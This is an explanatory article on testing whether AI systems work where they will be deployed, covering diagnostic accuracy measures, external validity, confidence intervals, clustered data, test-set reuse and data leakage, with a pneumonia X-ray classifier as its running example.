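# Testing whether an AI system works where it will be used: association studies, overfitting to the study population, and external validity

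## What a held-out test measures and what it is used to claim

People usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by a held-out test. The developers collect cases with known answers, keep some of them out of training, and count how often the system's outputs on these held-out data match the answers. If the system gets 90% of them right, people who then use it in a hospital or an office expect it to be right about 90% of the time there. They are inferring from one set of people, sites, tasks and conditions (the study population) to another (the target environment, where the system will be used). This inference sometimes fails badly, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it will.

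Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the held-out test's rise as a standard method to the needs of a funder. DARPA, a US defence research agency, had paid for years of AI research on the promise that translation or object recognition was months or a few years away. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow problems with public training data, and scored every entry on data the entrants had not seen. The scores showed which entry did better on one fixed problem. Researchers have since used similar scores to argue for much larger conclusions, about progress in a whole field or the general abilities of a language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each such conclusion needs further assumptions, which researchers should state.

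### The test, step by step

Suppose developers at Hospital A are building a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. They take 10,000 X-rays from the hospital's archive, one per patient, and label each with the verdict of a panel of radiologists who could also look at the patient's later records. Medical researchers call such a verdict the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition.

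The developers shuffle the 10,000 cases and set 1,000 aside. They train the classifier on the other 9,000. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring its outputs as close as possible to the reference answers. The classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score passes a threshold, which the developers also set using the training cases. They run the classifier on the 1,000 held-out cases only after training it and setting the threshold. They need separate cases because a large enough model can memorise the right answer for every training image and still be useless on new ones.

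Suppose 300 of the 1,000 held-out patients have pneumonia and the classifier flags 270 of them. Of the 700 without pneumonia, it flags 70 and does not flag the other 630.

This is an association study. It records the flag and the reference answer for many cases and estimates how strongly they go together. Its design resembles that of a survey that records coffee drinking and heart disease in a thousand people. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the target of a medical accuracy study as a summary of the relationship between a test and the presence or absence of a condition in a population. Such a study does not show how that relationship comes about. The four counts could be exactly the same whether the classifier responds to inflamed lung tissue or to a shortcut, some feature that happens to accompany pneumonia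 at Hospital A.

### What the numbers mean

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. It counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, though their consequences are very different, so medical studies normally report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (270 of 300, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (630 of 700, also 90%). A physician looking at a flag wants to know what share of flagged patients have pneumonia. This is the positive predictive value, here 270 of 340, or 79%.

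Developers can raise a classifier's sensitivity by lowering its threshold, but it will then also flag more people who don't have the condition. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Targeted test evaluation* that one can always pick a threshold that reaches a desired sensitivity, so a target for sensitivity without one for specificity is usually pointless.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example contains 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the patient with pneumonia scores higher, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering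 gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the threshold in use is useless. If the scanners at another hospital raised every score by the same amount, the AUC there would not change, but the same threshold would produce more false alarms.

Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the condition, which the classifier does not determine. Prevalence at Hospital A is 30%. Suppose a screening clinic with a prevalence of 2% buys the classifier, and sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%.

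| Per 1,000 people tested | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 300 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 2 |
| Without pneumonia | 700 | 980 |
| False alarms | 70 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 270/340 = 79% | 18/116 = 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In general, with prevalence $p$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}.$$

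About five in six flags at the clinic are wrong, even though the classifier has not changed. Its accuracy is still 90%, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem. Accuracy is a poor measure at this prevalence anyway, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time and miss every case.

The classifier may do even worse than this, because its sensitivity and specificity may not stay at 90%. Korevaar and colleagues write that a test's accuracy is "not a fixed property" and typically varies with the clinical setting and with how people use the test. Fierenz and colleagues write that a study is likely to overstate accuracy if it includes patients with severe disease and leaves out those who are hard to diagnose. Compared with the clinic's patients, an archive of people ill enough to come to Hospital A could easily be such a sample.

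### The same-distribution assumption

The step from 1,000 archived X-rays to any further patient needs a mathematical assumption. Write $f(x_i)$ for the classifier's output on X-ray $i$, $y_i$ for the reference answer, and $\ell$ for a penalty that is 0 when the two match and 1 when they do not. The test yields the average penalty over the $n$ held-out cases,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

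and the developers want the expected penalty on a new case,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define this second quantity, the generalization error, as the expected loss on a random future example. This error depends heavily on where the future example comes from.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which the average is a good estimate of the expected value. The held-out cases must have had no influence on the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that the average approaches the expected value as $n$ grows. The estimate applies to future cases if they come from the same distribution, which means they have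 the same mix of patients and images, the same share of pneumonia, and the same relation between what an X-ray looks like and whether the patient is ill.

Random splitting guarantees this only for the study population. Because the developers shuffled the archive, every patient had the same chance of being among the 1,000 held-out cases, and the training and held-out sets differ only by chance. Hospital A's peculiarities, such as its scanners, its referral habits and the way its radiologists settle doubtful cases, appear in both sets at about the same rate. A classifier that exploits them therefore also does well on the held-out cases. But no patient from Hospital B could have been in either set, so the held-out score estimates the expected error at Hospital A, $R_A$, and not the expected error at Hospital B, $R_B$. If the developers held out 100,000 cases from the same archive instead of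 1,000, they would know $R_A$ more precisely but would still learn nothing about the difference $R_B - R_A$.

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures in machine learning, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) warn that models developed at one institution to diagnose pneumonia on X-rays may not generalize to other hospitals, because equipment and patients differ. Developers cannot settle this by inspecting their own data. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable"; it serves as a guide for collecting data and as a limit on the population for which the estimate is valid.

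A small difference in the data may be enough to change a model's score. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to measure progress. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version by copying the original collection procedure, then retested well-known models on it. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were put together. If the cause had been the years researchers spent choosing models by their results on the old photographs, the gap should have been larger for the newer and better models, but it was smaller.

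The models still ranked in the same order from best to worst. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings generally replicate to a surprising degree, while absolute scores do not, even between similar datasets. That helps a researcher choose between methods, but it is of little use to Hospital B, which needs to know how many pneumonias it will miss. Rankings do not always carry over, either. Liao and colleagues cite an analysis in which a higher score on ImageNet did not make a model likely to do better on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

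### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports its conclusion for the cases studied. External validity is the degree to which the conclusion also holds in a stated target environment. The target must be stated because a test of the pneumonia classifier can have high external validity for a similar hospital across town and very little for the screening clinic.

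Internal validity must be established first, because a faulty measurement at Hospital A cannot support a forecast anywhere. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives two typical faults: too few test cases for a statistically sound conclusion, and wrong reference answers. A larger sample and better labels fix these faults but do not improve external validity.

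*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes a task, which is an abstract problem such as reading comprehension, from a learning problem, which is a concrete dataset together with a metric. It defines external validity as how far findings on one learning problem generalise to another. On this definition, a result can fail to generalise because the cases change. For example, models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages performed poorly on Reddit posts and *New York Times* articles. A result can also fail to generalise because the metric was a poor measure of what people want. BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation, has at times contradicted human rankings of the same translations. The paper advises developers to test on several datasets with several metrics, and to claim no more than those tests support.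 But in the 2021 review, which shares these three authors, more than 65% of a sample of 103 machine-learning papers used three datasets or fewer.

The definition is a little too narrow for someone deciding whether to use a classifier at Hospital B, because a second dataset is just one more study population. Doing well on archives from five hospitals is harder than doing well on one, and should raise confidence, but Hospital B may still differ from all five in a way that affects the classifier's performance.

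### Accuracy claims and effect claims

Suppose the classifier reaches 90% sensitivity and specificity at Hospital B. That result supports an accuracy claim, that the system's outputs are right at a stated rate in a stated setting. The hospital's managers probably care more about an effect claim, that using the system changes some outcome (deaths, days in hospital, hours until the first antibiotic) compared with not using it.

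The classifier's effect on patients does not follow from its accuracy. Hospital B's radiologists may already catch the same 90%, the flag may reach the physician after treatment has begun, or false alarms may put healthy people on antibiotics. A classifier with mediocre accuracy may still help a good deal if the few cases it catches are the ones that tired staff overlook at night. According to Fierenz and colleagues, a study of a therapy measures a change in patients' health, while a diagnostic study measures how well a decision procedure performs. Evidence for an effect claim needs a comparison between care with the system and care without it, preferably in a randomised trial.

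Korevaar and colleagues call trials of how testing affects patient outcomes "relatively rare", and add that developers generally need not show a reasonable balance of benefit and harm before a new test reaches the market. A letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), describes a similar gap in machine learning. Studies of a deployed model's usefulness should follow external validation (a test of the finished system on data from a source that played no part in its development), but researchers seldom do them, and external validation becomes the last step. Published results on a medical AI system are therefore likely to support only a claim about accuracy, even if the press release promises more.

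### Writing a claim that a test can refute

The claim "Our classifier detects pneumonia as well as a radiologist" is compatible with almost any result, because it doesn't specify which patients, which radiologists or how well. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* reports that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends a template sentence with blanks for the test, the condition and the participants. Filling in the blanks makes the claim more specific, but without a number, no result can contradict it. Korevaar and colleagues want researchers to set minimum values for both sensitivity and specificity before the study begins. They cite an analysis of 126 published accuracy studies, which found that only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis even loosely related to the study's aims.

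The minimum values should come from the consequences of errors, as Korevaar and colleagues show with a real case. Cohen and colleagues wanted to test rules that use signs and symptoms to predict whether a child's sore throat is a streptococcal infection, which calls for antibiotics. About 35 in 100 such children have one. Several clinical experts thought that a strategy should detect at least 80% to 90% of these infections, so the team set the minimum sensitivity at 85%, which means about 30 justified prescriptions per 100 children. At the time, at least 60 in 100 children got antibiotics, and the team wanted no more than 40. This left 10 unjustified prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, a specificity of about 85%. No rule met both minimums. One had estimates above 85% for both sensitivity and specificity, but the team counted it as a failure because its margins of error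 extended below 85%.

For the pneumonia classifier, a claim of this kind could read:

> Among adults for whom emergency physicians at Hospital B order a chest X-ray because of cough or fever, version 2.3 of the software, with the threshold at 0.4, flags at least 90% of patients with pneumonia and at most 10% of patients without it. The physicians use the flag to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. Two radiologists who have not seen the flag decide who has pneumonia. X-rays that the software cannot process count as flagged.

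The claim includes the version and threshold because retraining the classifier or changing its threshold makes it a different system with different error rates. It includes the physicians because they determine the mix of cases by choosing whom to X-ray. What they do with the flag determines how much harm an error does. Here a radiologist will still read the unflagged X-rays later, so a miss means delay, but in a hospital that sent unflagged patients home it could mean an untreated infection. If 10% of these patients have pneumonia, a classifier that only just satisfies the claim misses 10 cases per 1,000 patients and raises 90 false alarms alongside 90 correct flags. If Hospital B finds that unacceptable, it should change the minimum before the test, not after. Much of this is now part of good reporting. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*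 (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum criteria for such studies, and authors who fill in its checklist have to state the intended use, the place in the workflow, and their objectives and hypotheses.

How a study counts X-rays that the software cannot process can change its reported accuracy. Fierenz and colleagues show a similar effect in an invented study of CT scans for lung cancer, with 200 patients, 40 of whom have the disease and 64 of whom cough during the scan, which can blur the image. If the researchers take the scan results as they come, blurred or not, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%. If they count every cough as a positive result, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 69%. If they count every cough as a negative result, sensitivity is 30% and specificity is 94%.

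## Designing and analysing the test: samples, error margins and reused test sets

The classifier at Hospital A got 900 of its 1,000 held-out X-rays right. On another 1,000 from the same archive it might have got 885 or 910, so the 90% is an estimate, and readers need to know how far off it could be. That depends largely on decisions the evaluator makes before running the system about what counts as one independent case, how many cases to collect, and how to analyse the results. The evaluator computes an interval and compares systems only after making these decisions.

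### The margin of error

Score each case 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability $p$ on a randomly drawn patient, a single score has mean $p$ and variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

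$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095.$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% ± 1.9 points, or 88.1% to 91.9%. If the developers repeated the test many times with new patients from Hospital A and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy there. The interval doesn't account for wrong reference answers or for a different hospital.

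The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. The margin is wider for sensitivity than for accuracy, because only the 300 patients with pneumonia count towards sensitivity. With 270 of those 300 patients flagged, sensitivity is 90% and the interval is 86.6% to 93.4%.

### What counts as one case

Now suppose that the 1,000 scans come from 100 patients, ten each. A patient with an old scar on the lung may fool the classifier ten times, and the tenth mistake adds little to what the first one showed. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two scans of the same patient, and $m$ the number of scans per patient. The variance of the average is then larger than before by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

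$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5.$$

The 1 is each scan's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the patient's nine other scans. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.3$, and the interval widens to 85.6% to 94.4%. The 1,000 scans give about as much precision as 180 scans from different patients. A hospital that can label only 1,000 scans should take them from 1,000 different patients if it has that many.

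Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that estimates the correlation from the results themselves. Subtract the average score from each question's score, and add up the differences within each cluster of related questions (for example, all the questions on one passage). If $D_c$ is the total for cluster $c$, the standard error over $n$ questions is

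$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller measured a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%, so evaluators cannot predict the size of the correction from a test's format.

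Qiu (2026) checked the design effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing many small tests from a large pool of school mathematics problems. Each problem was a variant of a template, with different details filled in. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from test to test when the 100 problems in a test came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. For coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was far weaker, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

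Miller's correction needs many clusters. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole clusters from the test results, and its "95%" intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Two projects give little information about how much projects differ. Qiu therefore proposes estimating the correlation within clusters from earlier results on other clusters and widening the ordinary interval to match. For the models' single-attempt scores, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. Hospitals are also clusters, so a test at one hospital can't measure variation between hospitals.

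### How many cases to collect

Hospital B wants evidence that the classifier flags at least 90% of patients with pneumonia. The evidence is convincing only if the lower end of the interval is above 90%, so the classifier has to be somewhat better than the claim. Suppose its true sensitivity is 94%. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a test on 1,000 patients includes about 100 with the disease, and the classifier must flag at least 96 of them to meet this standard. The chance of this is only about one in four. It is called the test's power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists.

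For a minimum $p_0$ and an expected true value $p_1$, the number of patients with the condition needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

With $p_0 = 0.90$ and $p_1 = 0.94$, this comes to about 390 patients with pneumonia, or 3,900 patients in all. If Hospital B can't collect that many, it should know before starting that a good classifier will probably fail the test. It could also recruit extra patients with pneumonia, but the sample's prevalence would then be artificial, so the hospital couldn't calculate the positive predictive value directly from the sample.

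### Writing the analysis down first

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Japan and Kenya, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they run anything. If they adjust the test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Hospital B's claim already fixes the threshold, the minimum values and the treatment of X-rays that the software cannot process. Its plan should also state the date or number of patients at which the test ends.

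Evaluators who look at the results before choosing a comparison can find something favourable in almost any dataset. Suppose a team compares the classifier with a rival in 20 separate groups of patients, and the two are equally good in every group. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.25% for each, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. But this considerably reduces statistical power, so it is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads for a further study.

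Stopping early has a similar effect. If a team runs the usual 5% test at ten equally spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference between two equal systems about 19% of the time.

### Small samples and zero failures

The normal approximation is poor when the sample is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a system gets 19 of 20 cases right, the formula gives an interval of 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though 20 correct cases don't prove that the system is perfect.

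Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters in simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. At 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, was no cure. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy $p$ whose own standard error would make the observed score unsurprising. For an observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$ it is

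$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 76% to 99% for 19 of 20 and 84% to 100% for 20 of 20. For 900 of 1,000 it gives 88.0% to 91.7%, almost the same as before.

The main simulation gives the Bayesian method a slight advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval also did well without that assumption, so it is the simplest default for independent cases. Bowyer and colleagues were replying in part to Miller, who recommends the normal approximation but also advises test makers to write at least 1,000 questions, a size at which the two approaches hardly differ. They differ on small clustered tests, where Miller's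 correction also produced intervals that were too narrow.

Evaluators of rare and serious failures often observe none at all. Suppose Hospital A checks 1,000 X-rays and the software never attaches a flag to the wrong patient's record. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

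$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system makes no failures in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 X-rays without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, so a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year could still have about 150 failures. If the 1,000 X-rays came from only 100 patients, and failures depended entirely on the patient, $n$ would be 100 and the limit about 3%.

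The limit applies only to the conditions that the evaluator sampled. Suppose the software attaches the flag to the wrong record whenever an X-ray comes from a portable machine, and Hospital A takes one in 1,000 of its X-rays that way. The true failure rate there is 0.1%, which is below the limit, and a test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no portable X-rays. At a hospital that takes a fifth of its X-rays with portable machines, the failure rate is 20%. Testing more cases from Hospital A would eventually reveal the fault, but it would not put a limit on how often the fault occurs at other hospitals.

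### When the system's answers vary

The pneumonia classifier gives the same output every time it sees the same X-ray. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts. Let $x_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single answer to it. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

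$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 when $K = 1$. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so a larger cut requires more questions. The evaluator should average the answers to each question and compute the standard error across questions. Treating 100 questions with ten answers each as 1,000 independent cases is the same mistake as treating ten scans from each patient as independent.

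Some evaluators set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that it gives the same answer each time. Miller advises against this unless the model will run that way in use. In a true-or-false version of the example, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if it used to get it right more than half the time, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was already the total variance for a single answer. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't reduce the total variance, and averaging repeated answers no longer reduces it either.

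The claim being made determines whether the interval should include the variance between questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary, so the ordinary interval is too wide. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

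Keller and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required further assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine. Those assumptions can be partly checked. It is much harder to check what "all similar questions" means, because benchmark writers seldom draw their questions at random from any larger set. A narrow interval for generalized accuracy is evidence about users' questions only if the test questions are a fair sample of them.

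### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose a rival classifier scores 92% on the same 1,000 X-rays from Hospital A. If the evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of −0.5 to +4.5, so the rival may be no better. But many X-rays are easy or hard for both classifiers, and those cases tell the evaluator nothing about which is better. Suppose the rival is right on 40 X-rays that the first classifier gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that the first gets right. Giving each case a difference of +1, 0 or −1 and applying the ordinary formula to those differences yields a standard error of

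$$\sqrt{\frac{(40+20)/1000 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0077,$$

and an interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. The same X-rays now show that the rival is better at Hospital A.

According to Miller, the gain from such pairing requires no additional cases, only that evaluators keep and publish results for each question. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes paired and clustered comparisons from tables of these results. Even with pairing, a test still needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power, under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable.

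### Choosing the winner by its test score

These formulas all assume that nobody used the test results to choose the system. Suppose Hospital A's developers train 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, test them all on the same 1,000 cases, and report the best. The scores vary around 90% with a standard error of 0.95 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 91.8%. The usual interval around that score runs from 90.1% to 93.5%, which excludes the true accuracy. The developers have overfitted to the test set by choosing the version with the best score on it. The extra 1.8 points come from luck on these cases and will disappear on new ones.

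The inflation is smaller if the versions make the same mistakes, because chance then raises or lowers their scores together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named for this effect. If the scores of each pair of versions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to 0.9 points. The developers can avoid it altogether by choosing a version on one set of cases, usually called the validation set, and testing only that version on another.

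Selection also affects public rankings. On Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which this raised a model's score even when the variants were identical copies.

Larger errors become possible when developers use each result to design the next version. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with testing many finished models at once, which it considers of little concern with the ten thousand or more test cases typical of machine learning. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases whose answers are coin tosses, so that no system can truly do better than 50%. A developer submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees only their scores, the best of which is about 54%. The developer then reverses every set that scored below 50% and combines all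 100 by majority vote. The combination scores about 60% on the test, but still 50% on new coin tosses.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit this. The developers submit a classifier to a program called Thresholdout, which compares the classifier's accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, Thresholdout only confirms that they are. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. The developers therefore learn too little about the held-out cases to fit their classifier to them. The number of submissions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of submissions that overfit grows no faster than the square of the number of held-out cases. The proof assumes that the held-out cases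 are independent draws from one distribution, so the method cannot help when the classifier is moved to another hospital.

Dwork and colleagues also analyse a cruder method, in which developers learn only whether a classifier passed. After $k$ pass-or-fail answers there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so there are at most $2^k$ versions that the developers could submit next. If each version would have a 0.1% chance of a misleading result when fixed in advance, the chance for the version submitted after five answers is at most $2^5 \times 0.1\%$, or 3.2%. An evaluator who must reuse a test set can therefore reduce the risk of misleading results by reporting less. Contest organisers often report much more. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had by 2024 reported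 about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set

Models lost 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which could suggest severe overfitting, since researchers had tuned models on the same photographs for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded in a similar period from Flickr, the original source, gave online workers nearly the same instructions as the original team, and selected 10,000 images. The accuracy of the best model on the old photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

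Write $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for its error rates on the full populations from which they came. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket contains any effect of reuse, the second is the difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point, far too little to explain the drop. One model's scores are not enough to separate the first two brackets. The trend across models helps, because reuse should have hurt the newest and best models most. But accuracy on the new set was approximately $1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$ points, so each point gained on the old photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

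A further experiment suggested that the choice of images affected accuracy. The team recorded the share of workers who accepted each photograph as an example of its category, and used this share to build three correctly labelled test sets from the same Flickr photographs. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the original's acceptance rates, 3.2 points lower on a set where at least 70% of workers had accepted each image, and 2.1 points higher on the most widely accepted images. Changing only the selection rule therefore moved the average by about 14 points.

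Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the acceptance rates again and corrected a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched on them. They estimate that this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points they studied unexplained. The case against reuse as the main cause is strong, but reuse might account for some of that remainder. Recht and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out a roughly constant penalty for all models, which would leave the slope unchanged.

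Results from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, agree. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their final ranking depends on another part. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites an analysis by Roelofs and colleagues in which the visible scores predicted the final rankings remarkably well. This should not reassure a hospital with 300 labelled scans, because *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes research in which performance was often worse on a fresh test than on the data used for tuning, especially in datasets of about 1,000 cases or fewer.

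### Data leakage and the size of the dataset

Data leakage occurs when information about the held-out cases influences the system before the test. Developers may cause it by modifying the model until its held-out results improve, but it can also happen without their seeing those results. If they randomly split 1,000 scans of 100 patients into training and test sets, nearly every patient will have scans in both. The classifier can then learn to recognise a patient's ribs or pacemaker and recall the diagnosis, which will not work on a new patient. Leakage also occurs when a language model's training data includes public benchmark questions.

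Preparing the data before splitting it can cause leakage too. Suppose researchers have 5,000 measurements from each of 100 patients, keep the 20 that correlate most strongly with the disease, and only then set some patients aside for testing. Some of the 20 were chosen partly because they happened to fit the patients now in the test set, so the model will seem to work even if all 5,000 measurements are noise. Developers should therefore split the data by patient first, then use only the training patients to choose measurements, fill in missing values and set thresholds.

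The split is easy to get wrong. Qiu at first split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level, so no template was in both sets. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and nearly all the questions behind the first set were also behind templates in the second. Qiu had to repeat the analysis, splitting by original question instead.

Leakage may help explain why published accuracy in medical AI tends to fall as datasets grow, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. Berisha and Liss describe this pattern in Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped* and blame it on leakage and publication bias, the tendency for weak results to go unpublished. Both distort results most in small studies, where chance has a larger effect on the score. If every model in a field had a true accuracy of 75%, and journals published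 only the higher-scoring half of the studies, the average published accuracy would be about 80% for tests on 50 patients and about 76% for tests on 1,000. Models would appear to get worse with more data, although all of them were equally good.

Larger datasets may also include more varied patients and more hospitals. If so, the lower figure partly reflects a harder task, measured more fairly. One could separate the explanations by testing the models from small studies on new patients chosen in the same way as the original ones. If leakage and selective publication inflated the original scores, the models should score lower even on these patients.

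## How a system overfits its study population, and how to detect it

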